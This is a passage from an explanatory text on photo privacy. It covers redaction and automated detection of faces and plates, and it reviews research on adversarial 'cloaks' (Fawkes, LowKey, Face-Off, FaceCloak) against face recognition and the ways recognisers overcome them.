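Some facts are spread over the whole picture. A photo taken in a church may reveal somebody's religion even if the owner carefully covers the person. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), which prepares Indian traffic footage for release, also blurs the camera identifiers and timestamps printed on the frames. *Unsafe2Safe* (2026) uses a generative image editor to remove sensitive attributes, and checks how closely the faces and text still resemble the original. It reports that image software performed comparably on the edited pictures. This makes the method useful for training data,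 but people may not want such edits in photos they keep as memories.

In *Connecting Pixels to Privacy and Utility*, Orekondy, Fritz and Schiele (2018) measured how large the covered area needs to be. Their team outlined 24 kinds of private content in 8,473 photos, including faces, signatures, number plates and signs of physical disability. For 144 of the photos, they blacked out the private content in several sizes, from a quarter of the outlined area to four times as much. Five online workers judged each version. A picture counted as private if most of them said the private content was not visible, and as useful if most said the picture still conveyed the main content of the original.

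Blacking out exactly the outlined area made 94 percent of the pictures private. Covering less left the content visible, and covering more added very little privacy. Five of the nine failures happened because workers overlooked details in the question. The others included a wheelchair whose shadow was still visible and a distant person nobody had outlined.

Pictures became gradually less useful as the black area grew, and their usefulness depended heavily on how much of the picture the private content filled. Text such as names and phone numbers took up less than 1 percent of a picture on average, so people could cover four times the necessary area with little loss. Items such as passports and tickets filled about 45 percent, and covering them left only about one picture in ten useful.

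The 94 percent is easy to overrate because the workers were strangers who had to say whether, for example, a face was visible, and nobody asked them to identify the person. A picture of the man in the café with a black box over his face would count as private on this measure even if his sister could recognise him by his coat.

### Letting software find the private content

Orekondy and colleagues also trained software to find the private areas, and repeated the test with its masks. They varied how cautious the software was, which gave results from very private to very useful, and summarised these in one score, where 1 would mean full privacy with no loss of usefulness. The software scored 0.65, against 0.78 for areas outlined by hand. It did best on text, scoring 0.81 even though it located text poorly, because covering too much when hiding text makes the picture only slightly less useful.

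Detectors have improved a lot since 2018, at least for faces and number plates. Buettner and colleagues compared several free tools on 300 frames of their own street recordings, which contained 349 faces and 610 plates. They counted a face or plate as missed unless the tool covered at least 80 percent of it.

| Tool | Faces missed | Plates missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buettner and colleagues' own | 2.9% | 6.6% | 212 |
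| deface (faces only) | 3.4% | – | 414 |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 6.3% | 27.0% | 536 |
| EgoBlur, more sensitive setting | 40.1% | 36.2% | 184 |
| EgoBlur, default setting | 57.3% | 59.3% | 8 |

The comparison somewhat favours their own tool, since they had tuned it on these recordings. But on a public test set they had not used for tuning, it missed only 2.2 percent of faces and 4.5 percent of plates. It also raised 7,333 false alarms for plates, nearly as many as the 7,787 real ones.

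Most designers accept false alarms, because a published face is hard to take back, while a false alarm usually blurs only a small patch of the scene. In *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), the plate detector found 94 percent of plates in testing, and the designers then set it to treat any detection with confidence above 0.05 as a plate. False alarms matter more in *RoboCap-10k*, where they often cover the hands or tools that the videos are meant to show.

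Small faces remain difficult to detect. *RoboCap-10k* reports a detection rate of at best 69.8 percent for faces 24 to 32 pixels in size. It tracks each face through the video, so that if the detector misses the face in one frame, the neighbouring frames can be used to fill the gap, but this is not possible with a single photo.

Buettner and colleagues leave faces smaller than 8 by 8 pixels unblurred. On the public test set, removing this limit would have cut missed faces from 80 to 43 but added about 28,000 false alarms. They justify the limit with evidence that people can do no better than guess at unfamiliar faces whose pupils are only 10 pixels apart, which means a face about 25 pixels wide. They also warn that the limit does not guarantee protection against acquaintances or machines, so anyone who keeps the default has chosen to guard mainly against strangers, perhaps without realizing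 it.

A low miss rate can still be too high for a large collection. According to the EDPB, a dataset counts as anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it. If a tool covers 97.8 percent of faces and its misses are independent, the chance of covering all 100 faces in a set is 0.978¹⁰⁰, or about 11 percent. Real misses tend to cluster in difficult scenes, so the exact figure is unreliable, but someone still has to check the output.

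*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined a collection of web pictures whose compilers had used a detector to find and blur faces. The paper ran a second detector on 100,000 of the pictures, and it found faces in 1,445 where the original detector had found none. A manual check confirmed a human face in 59.1 percent of these. That is about 850 pictures, or nearly 1 in 100 of those tested, and it excludes any faces that both detectors missed.

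To find private content other than faces and plates, the owner can ask a multimodal model. Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?*, tested three small models on 67 attributes in 8,000 photos. The models rarely missed anything that human annotators had marked, but they also flagged much that the annotators had not. Hrynenko and colleagues checked 50 of these extra flags for each of five attributes. For age group, 64 percent were correct, and the annotators had overlooked the attribute. For gender, only 18 percent were correct, and the wrong flags were often for statues, drawings or dolls.

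These models can also be very sensitive to instructions. *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (2025) found that the model InstructBLIP labelled nearly every picture safe, but nearly every picture private when given a list of privacy categories. Current models are probably steadier, but even a perfect one could not tell from the pixels alone whether a woman minds her friends knowing which café she was in.

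*Beyond Blanket Masking* (2025), which deals with photos taken by blind and low-vision people, uses one model to find a private object and draw a rough box around it, and another to trace its outline. If the first model finds nothing, the second searches the whole picture. A tight outline preserves more of the scene than a box but leaves less margin for error.

### How people choose what to hide

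Before building *Imago Obscura*, its designers watched seven people with 18 months to ten years of image-editing experience hide private content in photos. Each participant chose photos from a collection and imagined a reason for sharing them and a privacy concern. They could use advanced tools, including ones that generate replacement content.

Many of them still picked a technique because it was convenient or familiar, not because it suited the risk. They often used blur or pixelation when other options would have worked better. Asked why they hadn't considered anything else, one participant said, "I just forgot how to do it."

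The purpose of sharing mattered too. Participants consistently saw number plates and laptop screens as risky, but those who worked on the same photo often hid different things, depending on the audience they had in mind. One blurred a bystander in a picture for a research paper so that readers would notice the blur. Another replaced a bystander's face with a professional model's, reasoning that models are public anyway. This protects the bystander, but it makes the model appear to have been somewhere they may never have been.

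A photo's purpose is a good reason to hide one thing and leave another visible, but familiarity with a tool is not evidence of whether it will work.

The finished assistant therefore first asks for the purpose and the concern, then lists risks in the photo and suggests at least two techniques for each sensitive item. Fifteen people tried it on photos they had already shared and on others they had held back for privacy reasons. Perceived risk fell by an average of 2.26 points on a five-point scale for the held-back photos and hardly changed for the shared ones.

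These scores describe how safe people felt, since nobody tried to extract the hidden information. The participants were all between 18 and 31 and had academic backgrounds. In a separate test with GPT-4o, now an old model, the assistant identified sensitive objects with about 70 percent accuracy. The assistant does not defend against fully automated adversaries, so it would not help the woman in the café photo against face search.

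### Marking up the café photo

The woman can now write down what to protect in her photo, and from whom.

| Private information | Unwanted viewers | What to mark | What should remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her identity | Face search software | Her face, for a cloak | The face her friends know |
| The man's identity | People and software | His whole figure and any reflection of it | The impression that somebody sat there |
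| The plate number | People and software | The whole plate and any reflection of it | The car |
| The location, if she minds | Strangers and software | Signs, shopfronts and recognisable buildings | The feel of a street café |

Marking only the man's face is not enough, because his coat could also identify him. If he is sitting at the edge of the picture, she could crop him out instead, which is more reliable than any detector, but the photo would no longer show the occupied table. She can mark a wide margin around the plate because it takes up so little of the photo. A neighbour might still recognise the car by a dent or a sticker, so she should mark those too if the owner's whereabouts could be sensitive.

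Whether to hide the location depends on what she wants from the photo. If she is recommending the café to her friends, the sign has to stay. If she doesn't want strangers to know where she spends her afternoons, covering the sign may not be enough, and she may have to replace most of the background or send the photo only to friends. Before choosing a method, she should also check the picture at full size for anyone she has overlooked, such as a waiter in the doorway.

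## Adding small perturbations to defeat face recognition

To make a cloak for the woman in the café photo, a program has to find pixel changes that move the embedding of her face as far as possible while the visible change stays within a limit, the perturbation budget. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, wrote this as an optimisation problem:

maximise over δ: Dist(Φ(x), Φ(x ⊕ δ)), subject to |δ| < ρ

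Here x is the original photo, δ is the cloak, and x ⊕ δ is the photo with the cloak added. Φ is a feature extractor, a network that turns a face into an embedding, and Dist is the distance between two embeddings. |δ| is how visible the cloak is, and ρ is the limit on that visibility.

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. Cloaking instead uses the whole perturbation budget to get the largest possible effect. The extra distance gives the woman a safety margin, since she doesn't know a face search company's threshold, and a change that only just works on her surrogate model may not transfer to the company's.

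The formula does not specify how to measure visibility, which feature extractor to use, or where to move the embedding, and cloaking tools differ mainly in these choices.

### Poisoning and evasion

In *poisoning*, cloaked photos corrupt the stored record of a person. Suppose a company copies the woman's cloaked photos from a social network and files them under her name. Later, a shop's camera captures uncloaked footage of her, and the company's software searches for a match. The search should fail because the stored photos have misleading embeddings.

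In *evasion*, the cloaked photo is the one somebody wants to identify. The database already holds ordinary photos of the woman, and a neighbour uploads the cloaked café photo to find out who she is. *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) calls the stored photos gallery images and the new photo a probe image. In these terms, evasion cloaks the probe image, whereas poisoning cloaks the gallery images.

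The word "poisoning" comes from attacks on a model's training data, and Shan and colleagues designed Fawkes against trackers who train a model on the people they want to recognise. Cherepanova and colleagues object that the best recognisers instead compare embeddings from a large network trained in advance. The distance between a cloaked photo and an ordinary one is then the same whichever of the two is in the database.

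Success then depends mainly on the other photos in the database. Poisoning works only if nearly all the stored photos of the woman are cloaked, since a new photo of her can match any ordinary one. In one test by Shan and colleagues, the share of attempts in which the tracker failed to identify the person dropped below 39 percent once more than 15 percent of the person's stored photos were uncloaked. Evasion can succeed even if every stored photo is ordinary, as long as the cloak moves the new photo far enough from all of them. The woman probably has years of ordinary photos online, so evasion is the more realistic aim for her.

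Cloaked photos of the same person may still match each other. Fawkes shifts the features of all the person's photos towards those of the same stranger, so a search with one cloaked photo could find the others. If one of those appears next to the person's name, the searcher can identify them despite the cloak.

One way to make up for uncloaked photos that a tracker already has, suggested by Shan and colleagues, is to open a second account under another name and fill it with photos of somebody else or of an invented face. Fawkes cloaks these photos so that their embeddings are close to those of the user's real face, which gives the tracker two competing names for it. When the user knew which feature extractor the tracker had, the protection rate stayed above 87 percent as long as less than 31 percent of the stored photos were uncloaked. When the user knew only that it was one of four, the rate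 was above 65 percent.

*FoggySight* (2021) proposes a collective defense against face search services. Many people upload altered photos, which crowd out the unaltered photos the service collected earlier. This would protect people who don't hide their faces in public, but it requires a lot of coordination.

### How Fawkes computes a cloak

Fawkes begins by choosing a stranger who looks very different from the user, at least to the feature extractor. It picks K people at random from a public collection of faces and averages the embeddings of each person's photos to get a centre, C_k. The target T is then

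T = argmax over k of [ min over x of Dist(Φ(x), C_k) ]

The program measures the distance from each candidate's centre to the closest of the user's photos, then chooses the candidate with the largest distance as the target. In one illustration, the user is Gwyneth Paltrow and the target is Patrick Dempsey.

The program then pairs each of the user's photos with a random photo of the target, x_T, and solves

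minimise over δ: Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x ⊕ δ)), subject to |δ| < ρ

In practice, Fawkes pulls the embedding towards that of a real face instead of pushing it as far as possible in any direction. According to Shan and colleagues, having a target makes the search faster and avoids extreme embeddings that a tracker could easily spot. Each photo also gets a different cloak, which should make the cloaks harder to detect and remove.

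The target doesn't have to be in the tracker's database. A model trained on the cloaked photos learns to associate the user with facial features close to the target's. An ordinary photo of the user has features far from those and probably closer to somebody else's in the database, so the model gives that person's name. This works only if somebody else is close enough. In one test, the protection rate was 68 percent with only two people in the model and above 99 percent with more than six.

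To handle the budget, Fawkes turns it into a penalty:

minimise over δ: Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x ⊕ δ)) + λ · max(|δ| − ρ, 0)

The penalty is zero while the cloak stays within the budget, then grows with the excess at a rate set by λ. With a moderate λ, a cloak can go slightly over budget if this brings the embedding much closer to the target. By the formula, a huge λ only enforces the budget, so the cloaked photo will look identical to the original only if the budget is too small to allow visible changes. Shan and colleagues, however, write that the two become visually identical as λ goes to infinity. The program improves the cloak in 1,000 small steps per photo.

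### Measuring visibility with DSSIM

A limit on how much each pixel may change, as in the fast gradient sign method, ignores the picture underneath. Fawkes instead measures |δ| with the structural dissimilarity index, or DSSIM. This is based on an index of similarity, SSIM, which compares two pictures one small window at a time. In the usual definition,

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

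DSSIM = (1 − SSIM) / 2

Within a window, μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two pictures, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances in brightness, and σ₁₂ is the covariance, which measures how closely their light and dark areas coincide. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. The picture's score is the average over all windows. Two identical pictures have an SSIM of 1 and a DSSIM of 0. The DSSIM budget of 0.007 that Shan and colleagues mostly used corresponds to an SSIM of 0.986.

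For example, suppose the program adds random noise with a standard deviation of 5 brightness steps. In hair, where the brightness already has a standard deviation of 20 steps, the DSSIM is about 0.014. On smooth skin, where the brightness has a standard deviation of only 5 steps, it is about 0.094 (both with the usual c₂ of about 58.5). The same noise uses more than six times as much of the budget on skin as in hair, which makes sense because people see noise more easily on smooth skin.

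DSSIM is averaged over the whole picture, so a cloak can stay within its DSSIM budget and still leave a visible mark where a few windows change a lot.

### Fawkes' original results

Shan and colleagues trained four feature extractors, using two face datasets and two network designs. When the user and the tracker had the same extractor, the protection rate was 100 percent for perturbation budgets above 0.005.

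When the extractors differed, an ordinary cloak could move the embedding only slightly towards the target. Shan and colleagues solved this by training the user's extractor further on adversarial examples. This training makes the extractor less sensitive to small changes, and a cloak that still moves its embeddings is more likely to work on other networks too. With these robust extractors, protection rates were at least 95 percent for every combination they tried.

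They also tested three commercial services with 82 photos of one co-author. They uploaded 50 as the stored photos, with or without cloaks, and searched with the other 32, which had no cloaks.

| Service | No cloak | Ordinary cloak | Cloak from a robust extractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

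The middle column shows how strongly protection depends on the surrogate. The same kind of cloak protected every photo on one service, 11 of 32 on another, and none on the third.

The perfect scores in the last column come from one person and 32 searches, so they are weak evidence about people in general. Cherepanova and colleagues also criticise the test for counting only the best match, because users such as police often work from a list of suspects. In their own, much larger test, Fawkes gave little protection.

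Robust training can help the tracker as well. When Shan and colleagues gave the tracker a much more robust network than the user's, the protection rate was only 64 percent. Raising the perturbation budget above 0.01 brought the rate back to 100 percent but made the cloak more visible.

### LowKey

Cherepanova and colleagues designed LowKey for recognisers that compare embeddings. It has no target person and no fixed budget. Instead, it looks for an altered photo x′ that solves

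maximise over x′: (1/2n) Σᵢ [ ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖² ] − w · LPIPS(x, x′)

The first distance in the square brackets is between the embeddings of the original and the altered face. A is the usual preparation of a face for a recogniser, ending in a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, so the optimisation takes these steps into account. The sum covers n surrogates, f₁ to f_n. LowKey uses four, one for each combination of two network designs and two training methods.

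In the second distance, G blurs the altered photo slightly. A cloak that scores well on both distances can't consist only of fine noise, because the blur would remove it. Cherepanova and colleagues tested this by adding a blurring step to several recognisers. The recognisers' first match was correct for 13 to 23 percent of faces cloaked without the blur term, but for at most 1 percent of faces cloaked with it.

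LPIPS measures visible difference using the features of a network trained to classify images. The weight w, normally 0.05, sets how much appearance counts. The amount of change varies from photo to photo, so the user can't rely on a maximum.

Using several surrogates made the cloaks much more effective. One recogniser tested had a smaller network than any of the four surrogates. It listed the right person among its 50 best matches in 7 to 46 percent of searches when the cloaks were made with one surrogate, depending on which one, and in 4.2 percent when they were made with all four.

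Cherepanova and colleagues tested cloaking on Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial face recognition services. They cloaked the stored photos of 100 of the 530 people in a collection, and for the Amazon test they added a million photos of other people to it. Amazon's 50 best matches included the right person in 2.4 percent of searches, compared with 95.4 percent without cloaks. Microsoft's first match was correct in 0.1 percent of searches, compared with 90.5 percent.

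They then tried to make the cloaks less visible by raising w from 0.05 to 0.08. Amazon's figure rose from 2.4 to 17.2 percent and Microsoft's from 0.1 to 5.5 percent, so even a fairly small improvement in appearance greatly weakened the protection.

### Why cloaks show on large photos

Shan and colleagues judged a cloak with a DSSIM of 0.007 to be barely detectable by eye on a full-size colour photo. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) came to a different conclusion in *Oriole* after running Fawkes with the same budget, number of steps and learning rate on 54 high-quality photos. Each photo had more than 3 million pixels, over 300 times as many as the photos in one of the collections that Shan and colleagues had used.

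The changes were clearly visible, including wrinkles, shadows and irregular purple spots on a boy's face. Chen and colleagues agree that Fawkes is imperceptible on small pictures, but they expect people won't want to post large ones that look like this. Neither team asked independent viewers to judge cloaks at this budget, so the disagreement rests on the researchers' own judgments of different photos. The larger photos are more relevant to people with modern phones.

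The size of the photo probably matters because recognisers shrink faces before they analyse them. If a face is 1,120 pixels wide and the recogniser shrinks it to 112, each pixel in the small version is roughly the average of a 10-by-10-pixel block in the original. Fine noise within a block mostly cancels out. To have an effect, the cloak has to shift the pixels across a whole block in the same direction, which can look like a spot or a stain on the face.

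Cherepanova and colleagues write that LowKey and Fawkes both make noticeable changes to photos. Fawkes can add what looks like a moustache or lines on the nose, while LowKey mostly alters the texture of the skin and adds spots. They also tested LowKey on full-size photos of ten people, stopping the optimisation after different numbers of steps. After 10 steps, Amazon's service still had the right person among its 50 best matches in 94.5 percent of searches. After 50 steps, which changed the photos much more, the figure was 32.5 percent, still far above the 2.4 percent in the main test. They advise users to protect smaller versions of their photos.

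The woman can easily follow this advice, since a photo on a social network rarely needs 12 million pixels. Shrinking it before adding the cloak should allow a less visible change.

### How much change people accept

A cloak can be visible if its users don't mind seeing it. In *Face-Off*, Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues (2020) asked people how visible a cloak they would accept. Their evasion tool alters a photo before the user uploads it to a social network, so that the network can't match the face to the right name.

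The program finds the face, shrinks it, and computes a perturbation on a surrogate. In the simplest version, it maximises the average distance between the altered face and a set of the user's other photos. In another version, it moves the face towards a chosen person, and a setting called the margin, κ, determines how clearly the altered face has to match that person instead of the user. The program then enlarges the perturbation to fit the original photo and multiplies it by an amplification factor α before adding it:

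x + α · δ

Amplification takes little computation because it only multiplies a perturbation that the program has already computed. An α of 2 doubles the change to every pixel. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that α affected transfer more than κ did. They also asked fifty people to compare pairs of photos in which the program had limited either the largest change to any pixel or the overall size of the change. People preferred one kind 468 times and the other 532 times, which is compatible with having no preference.

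The main user studies had 423 participants, recruited through Amazon's online work platform. In the portrait condition, 167 people rated photos that mostly showed a face. In the background condition, 163 people rated a photo in which the face took up only a small area. Participants in these two conditions each saw 20 versions with amplification factors between 1.4 and 2.4, and rated how much they agreed that they would have no problem uploading each one to social media. The remaining 93 people uploaded a photo of their own and rated the altered version.

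For portraits, only 40 percent of the participants had no problem uploading at least one of the altered versions. In the background condition, most people would have uploaded the photo at every strength except the highest ones, 2.2 to 2.4. One participant saw no difference and wondered whether the researchers were showing the same photo repeatedly.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues counted people as privacy-conscious if they agreed with all four statements expressing concern about privacy. This group accepted altered portraits somewhat more often than the others did. Among people who had uploaded their own photos, nearly all the privacy-conscious ones would have posted the altered version at any perturbation strength tested, and most of the others were neutral or agreed that they would.

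The altered photos that people accepted may not have protected them very much. In a separate experiment, Chandrasekaran and colleagues took photos of six celebrities, altered them to match one another, and checked how often the right name was still among the three best matches. The complete results are in the published version, *Face-Off* (2021). With the margin at its lowest setting, they were as follows:

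| Amplification | Face++ | Microsoft Azure Face | Amazon Rekognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 | 96% | 78% | 95% |
| 3.4 | 78% | 34% | 75% |
| 5.0 | 54% | 16% | 55% |
| 6.6 | 40% | 12% | 40% |
| 8.2 | 22% | 6% | 35% |

Participants in the user studies rated pictures with factors of up to 2.4. At a factor of 1.8, all three services still usually or nearly always included the right name in their top three results. Protection became substantial on Microsoft's service at 3.4, but no participants had rated pictures at that level.

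The two experiments may not be directly comparable, because their attack settings may differ. The pictures for the user studies seem to come from an earlier experiment with another surrogate and fewer optimisation steps. The amplification factor only multiplies the program's initial perturbation, so 1.8 could mean a stronger change in one experiment than in the other. Chandrasekaran and colleagues chose the range from 1.4 to 2.4 because it gave some protection in verification, where a service compares only two photos, but staying out of a top-three list is harder. Even so, the user studies are not good evidence that people accept cloaks that work.

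The café photo is between the two conditions. The woman's face fills less of the frame than in a portrait, but her friends will look at her first. She cares about face search, so she might well accept a little noise on her cheeks.

Protection may also depend on who is in the picture. Chandrasekaran and colleagues noticed that for some people, including members of minorities, even strongly amplified perturbations failed against the commercial services. They suspect biased training data in both the surrogate models and the services, but stress that this observation is not conclusive.

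### FaceCloak

Fawkes and LowKey repeat the optimisation for every photo. Other tools compute one perturbation per person and add it to all of that person's photos, but the earlier ones needed many photos of the user. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) presented FaceCloak, which needs only one.

FaceCloak turns this photo into an embedding and passes it to a generative model, which creates eight artificial photos of the same person with different expressions, lighting, poses and backgrounds. The program then searches for one cloak that works on all eight. It picks two other people's photos from a database, the one most similar to the user (G⁺) and the one least similar (G⁻), and minimises

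(1/n) Σᵢ [ ‖φ(A(Sᵢ + δ)) − φ(G⁻)‖ − ‖φ(A(Sᵢ + δ)) − φ(G⁺)‖ ]

Here Sᵢ is one of the n artificial photos, φ computes embeddings, and A restricts where the cloak may be strong. The formula moves the user's embedding towards that of a very different face and away from that of a similar one.

Most pixels may change by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps. The limit is 32 steps in boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth, and in finely detailed areas, where noise is harder to see. The optimisation also identifies which other pixels matter most.

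Yahn and colleagues tested FaceCloak on photos of 500 ordinary people. For each test of evasion, they cloaked one photo of a person and searched for a match among the person's other, uncloaked photos and 10,000 photos of strangers. The following table shows how often each of six recognisers failed, using cloaks computed on an ArcFace surrogate.

| Recogniser | Best match was a stranger | All five best matches were strangers |
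| --- | --- | --- |
| ArcFace | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| CosFace | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| SFace | 80.5% | 71.7% |
| MobileNet | 82.2% | 76.0% |
| SENet | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| IR50 | 96.9% | 94.7% |
| Average | 85.4% | 79.3% |

The averages for the best match were 86.7 and 88.3 percent with two other surrogates. On photos of 500 celebrities, they were about 81 percent with each surrogate.

These results are good for cloaks that the program computed without seeing the photos they would protect, but they are not good enough to rely on. In about one case in five, another photo of the person still appeared among the first five matches. If such failures were independent, five cloaked photos would have about a 31 percent chance (0.793⁵) of all staying hidden. The tests also did not include any commercial face recognition service.

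On nearly every recogniser, FaceCloak beat earlier tools that use one cloak per person. Yahn and colleagues call the comparison fair because all the tools had a limit of 8 brightness steps, but FaceCloak alone could go up to 32 steps in parts of the face. In their own tests, FaceCloak without its special rules for parts of the picture averaged 76.6 percent over the three surrogates, slightly below the roughly 79 percent of the best version of AdvCloak, an earlier tool. Allowing stronger changes around the eyes, nose and mouth raised FaceCloak's average to 85.8 percent, and all the other rules together added just one more percentage point. Most of FaceCloak's lead therefore seems to come from being allowed larger changes where faces differ most.

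To relate protection to visibility, Yahn and colleagues varied the budget and plotted the protection rate against SSIM. At an SSIM of 0.95, cloaks computed on one recogniser protected close to 70 percent of photos from five others. That SSIM corresponds to a DSSIM of 0.025, more than three times the budget of 0.007 at which Chen and colleagues saw spots in photos. The comparison is rough because the teams used different photos and may have computed SSIM differently. In another test, with a higher general limit of 12 brightness steps, the average SSIM was only 0.81.

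Yahn and colleagues used several computed measures and sample pictures to judge image quality, which they found comparable to that of other tools. They didn't ask people to rate the photos. Elsayed and colleagues used the same limit of 32 steps in their experiment on human vision and considered changes that large noticeable to people.

A larger perturbation budget helped much more against some recognisers than others. Between the smallest and largest of eight budgets, the protection rate rose from 58.0 to 94.4 percent against SENet, but only from 71.8 to 73.6 percent against MobileNet. A user who accepts more noise may gain very little if the unknown recogniser behaves like MobileNet.

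### The cost of a cloak

Computing time has been one of the main obstacles for ordinary users. Cherepanova and colleagues measured an average of 54 seconds per photo for Fawkes and 32 seconds for LowKey on the same graphics card. At those speeds, an album of 200 photos would take about three hours with Fawkes and nearly two with LowKey.

FaceCloak does most of its computing only once per person. Ten optimisation steps on eight artificial photos are enough. More of either made little difference; for example, the protection rate was 75.0 percent with 10 steps and 74.3 percent with 16. Protecting each new photo then takes a simple addition, which any phone can do. Yahn and colleagues give no running times, but they consider the initial optimisation too demanding for a typical consumer device.

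A user without a suitable computer has to send at least one unprotected photo to somebody else's server. LowKey's website offers such a service for single photos. According to the site, processing typically takes about 30 seconds, and each photo is deleted immediately afterwards. FaceCloak exposes less because it needs only one upload per person, but the user still has to trust the operator with a clear picture of the face she wants to hide.

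FaceCloak saves work by adding the same pattern to all of a person's photos, but anyone who obtains that pattern, or estimates it from enough of the photos, could try to subtract it from every one. The protection rates don't account for this risk. Shan and colleagues gave every photo a different cloak partly to make the cloaks harder to remove.

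## Whether invisible protection holds after the picture is published

The woman in the café photo can improve her cloak only until she posts the picture. After that, anyone may keep a copy, which a better cloaking tool can't protect. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that poisoning therefore cannot protect people from companies that collect photos now and match new ones against them later. The company can try new recognisers on the photos it has kept, and the protection fails as soon as the cloak doesn't fool one of them.

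Suppose the woman posts cloaked photos in 2026 and switches to a stronger tool in 2028. In 2029 the company gets a recogniser that withstands the 2026 tool but not the 2028 one. The company can ignore everything she has posted since 2028 and match new footage of her against the 2026 photos. Faces change slowly enough that a recogniser with photos of somebody at 20 can still reliably identify them at 30. This is why Radiya-Dixit and colleagues don't expect an arms race in which each side keeps catching up. A better recogniser also works on pictures that are already published, which a better cloak can no longer protect.

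The company can get such a recogniser by waiting for progress in computer vision, without knowing that cloaks exist. It can also train its recogniser on photos it has cloaked itself, because a cloaking tool for ordinary people has to be public. This is easier than making a recogniser robust in general, because the cloaks on photos already collected can't change in response.

### Newer and adapted recognisers

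Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both routes on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities, 20 of whom took turns as the protected user. Each time, the researchers cloaked all of that person's stored photos and searched with other, uncloaked photos of the same person. A search failed if the closest stored photo showed somebody else. The table gives the share of failed searches where they report it.

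| Recogniser | Fawkes, July 2020 version | Fawkes, April 2021 version | LowKey, January 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebFace, an older model | 55% | 73–77% | 73–77% |
| Celeb1M, an older model | Little effect | 100% | Protects |
| MagFace, March 2021 | Little effect | Little effect | Protects |
| CLIP, trained further on faces | Little effect | Little effect | 16% |
| WebFace, adapted to the tools | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

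Without cloaks, WebFace failed in 8 percent of searches. The adapted version, trained on cloaked photos of other celebrities, identified the protected users as reliably as it identified everyone else.

The 2021 version of Fawkes worked perfectly against Celeb1M, the model it uses as its surrogate. But it could not help people who had already posted photos cloaked with the old version. When half of a user's photos had the old cloak and half had the new one, Celeb1M failed in only 6 percent of searches.

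LowKey did better, and of the unadapted models only CLIP defeated it. LowKey still roughly doubled CLIP's error rate, from about 8 to 16 percent, but that is far too little to rely on. CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, so this result is better evidence of how LowKey fares against an unfamiliar kind of model than against a later one.

Another experiment tested the effect of time more directly, using photos of ordinary objects. The researchers computed perturbations of up to 16 brightness steps on four image classifiers available in 2015, then tried them on newer ones. A classifier from December 2015 got 8 percent of the altered pictures right, compared with 76 percent of the originals. One from 2020 got 57 percent right, compared with 83 percent, so the perturbations were much less effective against it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the old perturbations nearly ineffective against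 later models, but that seems too strong, because they still lowered the 2020 classifier's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

A robust recogniser may be less accurate on ordinary photos, so a company can keep its most accurate one and use the robust one only when the first finds no close match. In the tests, this combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone, and fewer than 2 percent of ordinary photos had to go through both.

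Software can also detect cloaks. A detector trained on photos of 25 people flagged 99.8 percent of the cloaked photos of 20 others, and almost every photo it flagged was cloaked. It still caught 98.4 percent when the photos were cloaked at Fawkes' weakest setting. A company could discard the cloaked photos and keep the rest, and a single uncloaked photo among a person's stored ones considerably reduced protection. The company could also use photos from before the first cloaking tools came out, which most people have online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that the police might take an interest in people whose photos contain cloaks.

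The photos in these experiments were already cropped to the face, and only one person used a cloak at a time, both of which may have helped the recogniser. The experiments counted only the closest match, which helped the cloaks, since an investigator may look through 50 candidates. A repeat with 150 celebrities gave similar results. The experiments did not include a commercial service, so they show only what a company could do.

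### Three replies

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues restrict the argument to poisoning. In evasion, a person alters the picture that somebody will search with, so the company has to choose its recogniser first and the person can respond to it. This helps someone who controls when the search happens, for example by wearing printed glasses that fool a camera. It helps the woman in the café photo less, because her neighbour can upload the photo to a face search engine next week or in five years, and the company may have replaced its recogniser by then. She could test her cloak on today's services before posting, but that would mean giving them pictures of her face. Evasion is still the better option for her, but she can't assume that it will last.

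Most snoops will not adapt their tools to defeat a cloak, so it can still work against someone who runs an old free recogniser at home. Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of protective perturbations, distinguish routine processing by people who know nothing of the protection from deliberate countermeasures. The neighbour surely belongs with the first group, but the company that runs the search engine can adapt its recogniser once for all its customers, or defeat the cloak by accident in a routine update.

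Protection that eventually fails may also be worthwhile if it makes tracking slower and more expensive. But the added expense seems small for a large company, since Radiya-Dixit and colleagues needed only 500 short training steps to adapt a recogniser that was already somewhat robust. A tool that gave each user secret random patterns might make adaptation harder, but they describe this as an open problem, and it would not stop a company that waits.

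A better reason to use a cloak is to delay identification. Someone who attends a demonstration may mainly need to avoid being identified over the next few weeks. This works only if they know the protection is temporary. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry about people who trust the cloak and so post photos they would otherwise have kept offline. The researchers see legislation as the real remedy.

### Compression, filters and purification

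Social networks also resize and compress photos, and an adversary who suspects a perturbation can try to remove it. Most recent studies of these effects concern image generators rather than face recognition. The tools they test make the same kind of faint changes as cloaks, so their failures are relevant to the woman, but the numbers do not apply to her case.

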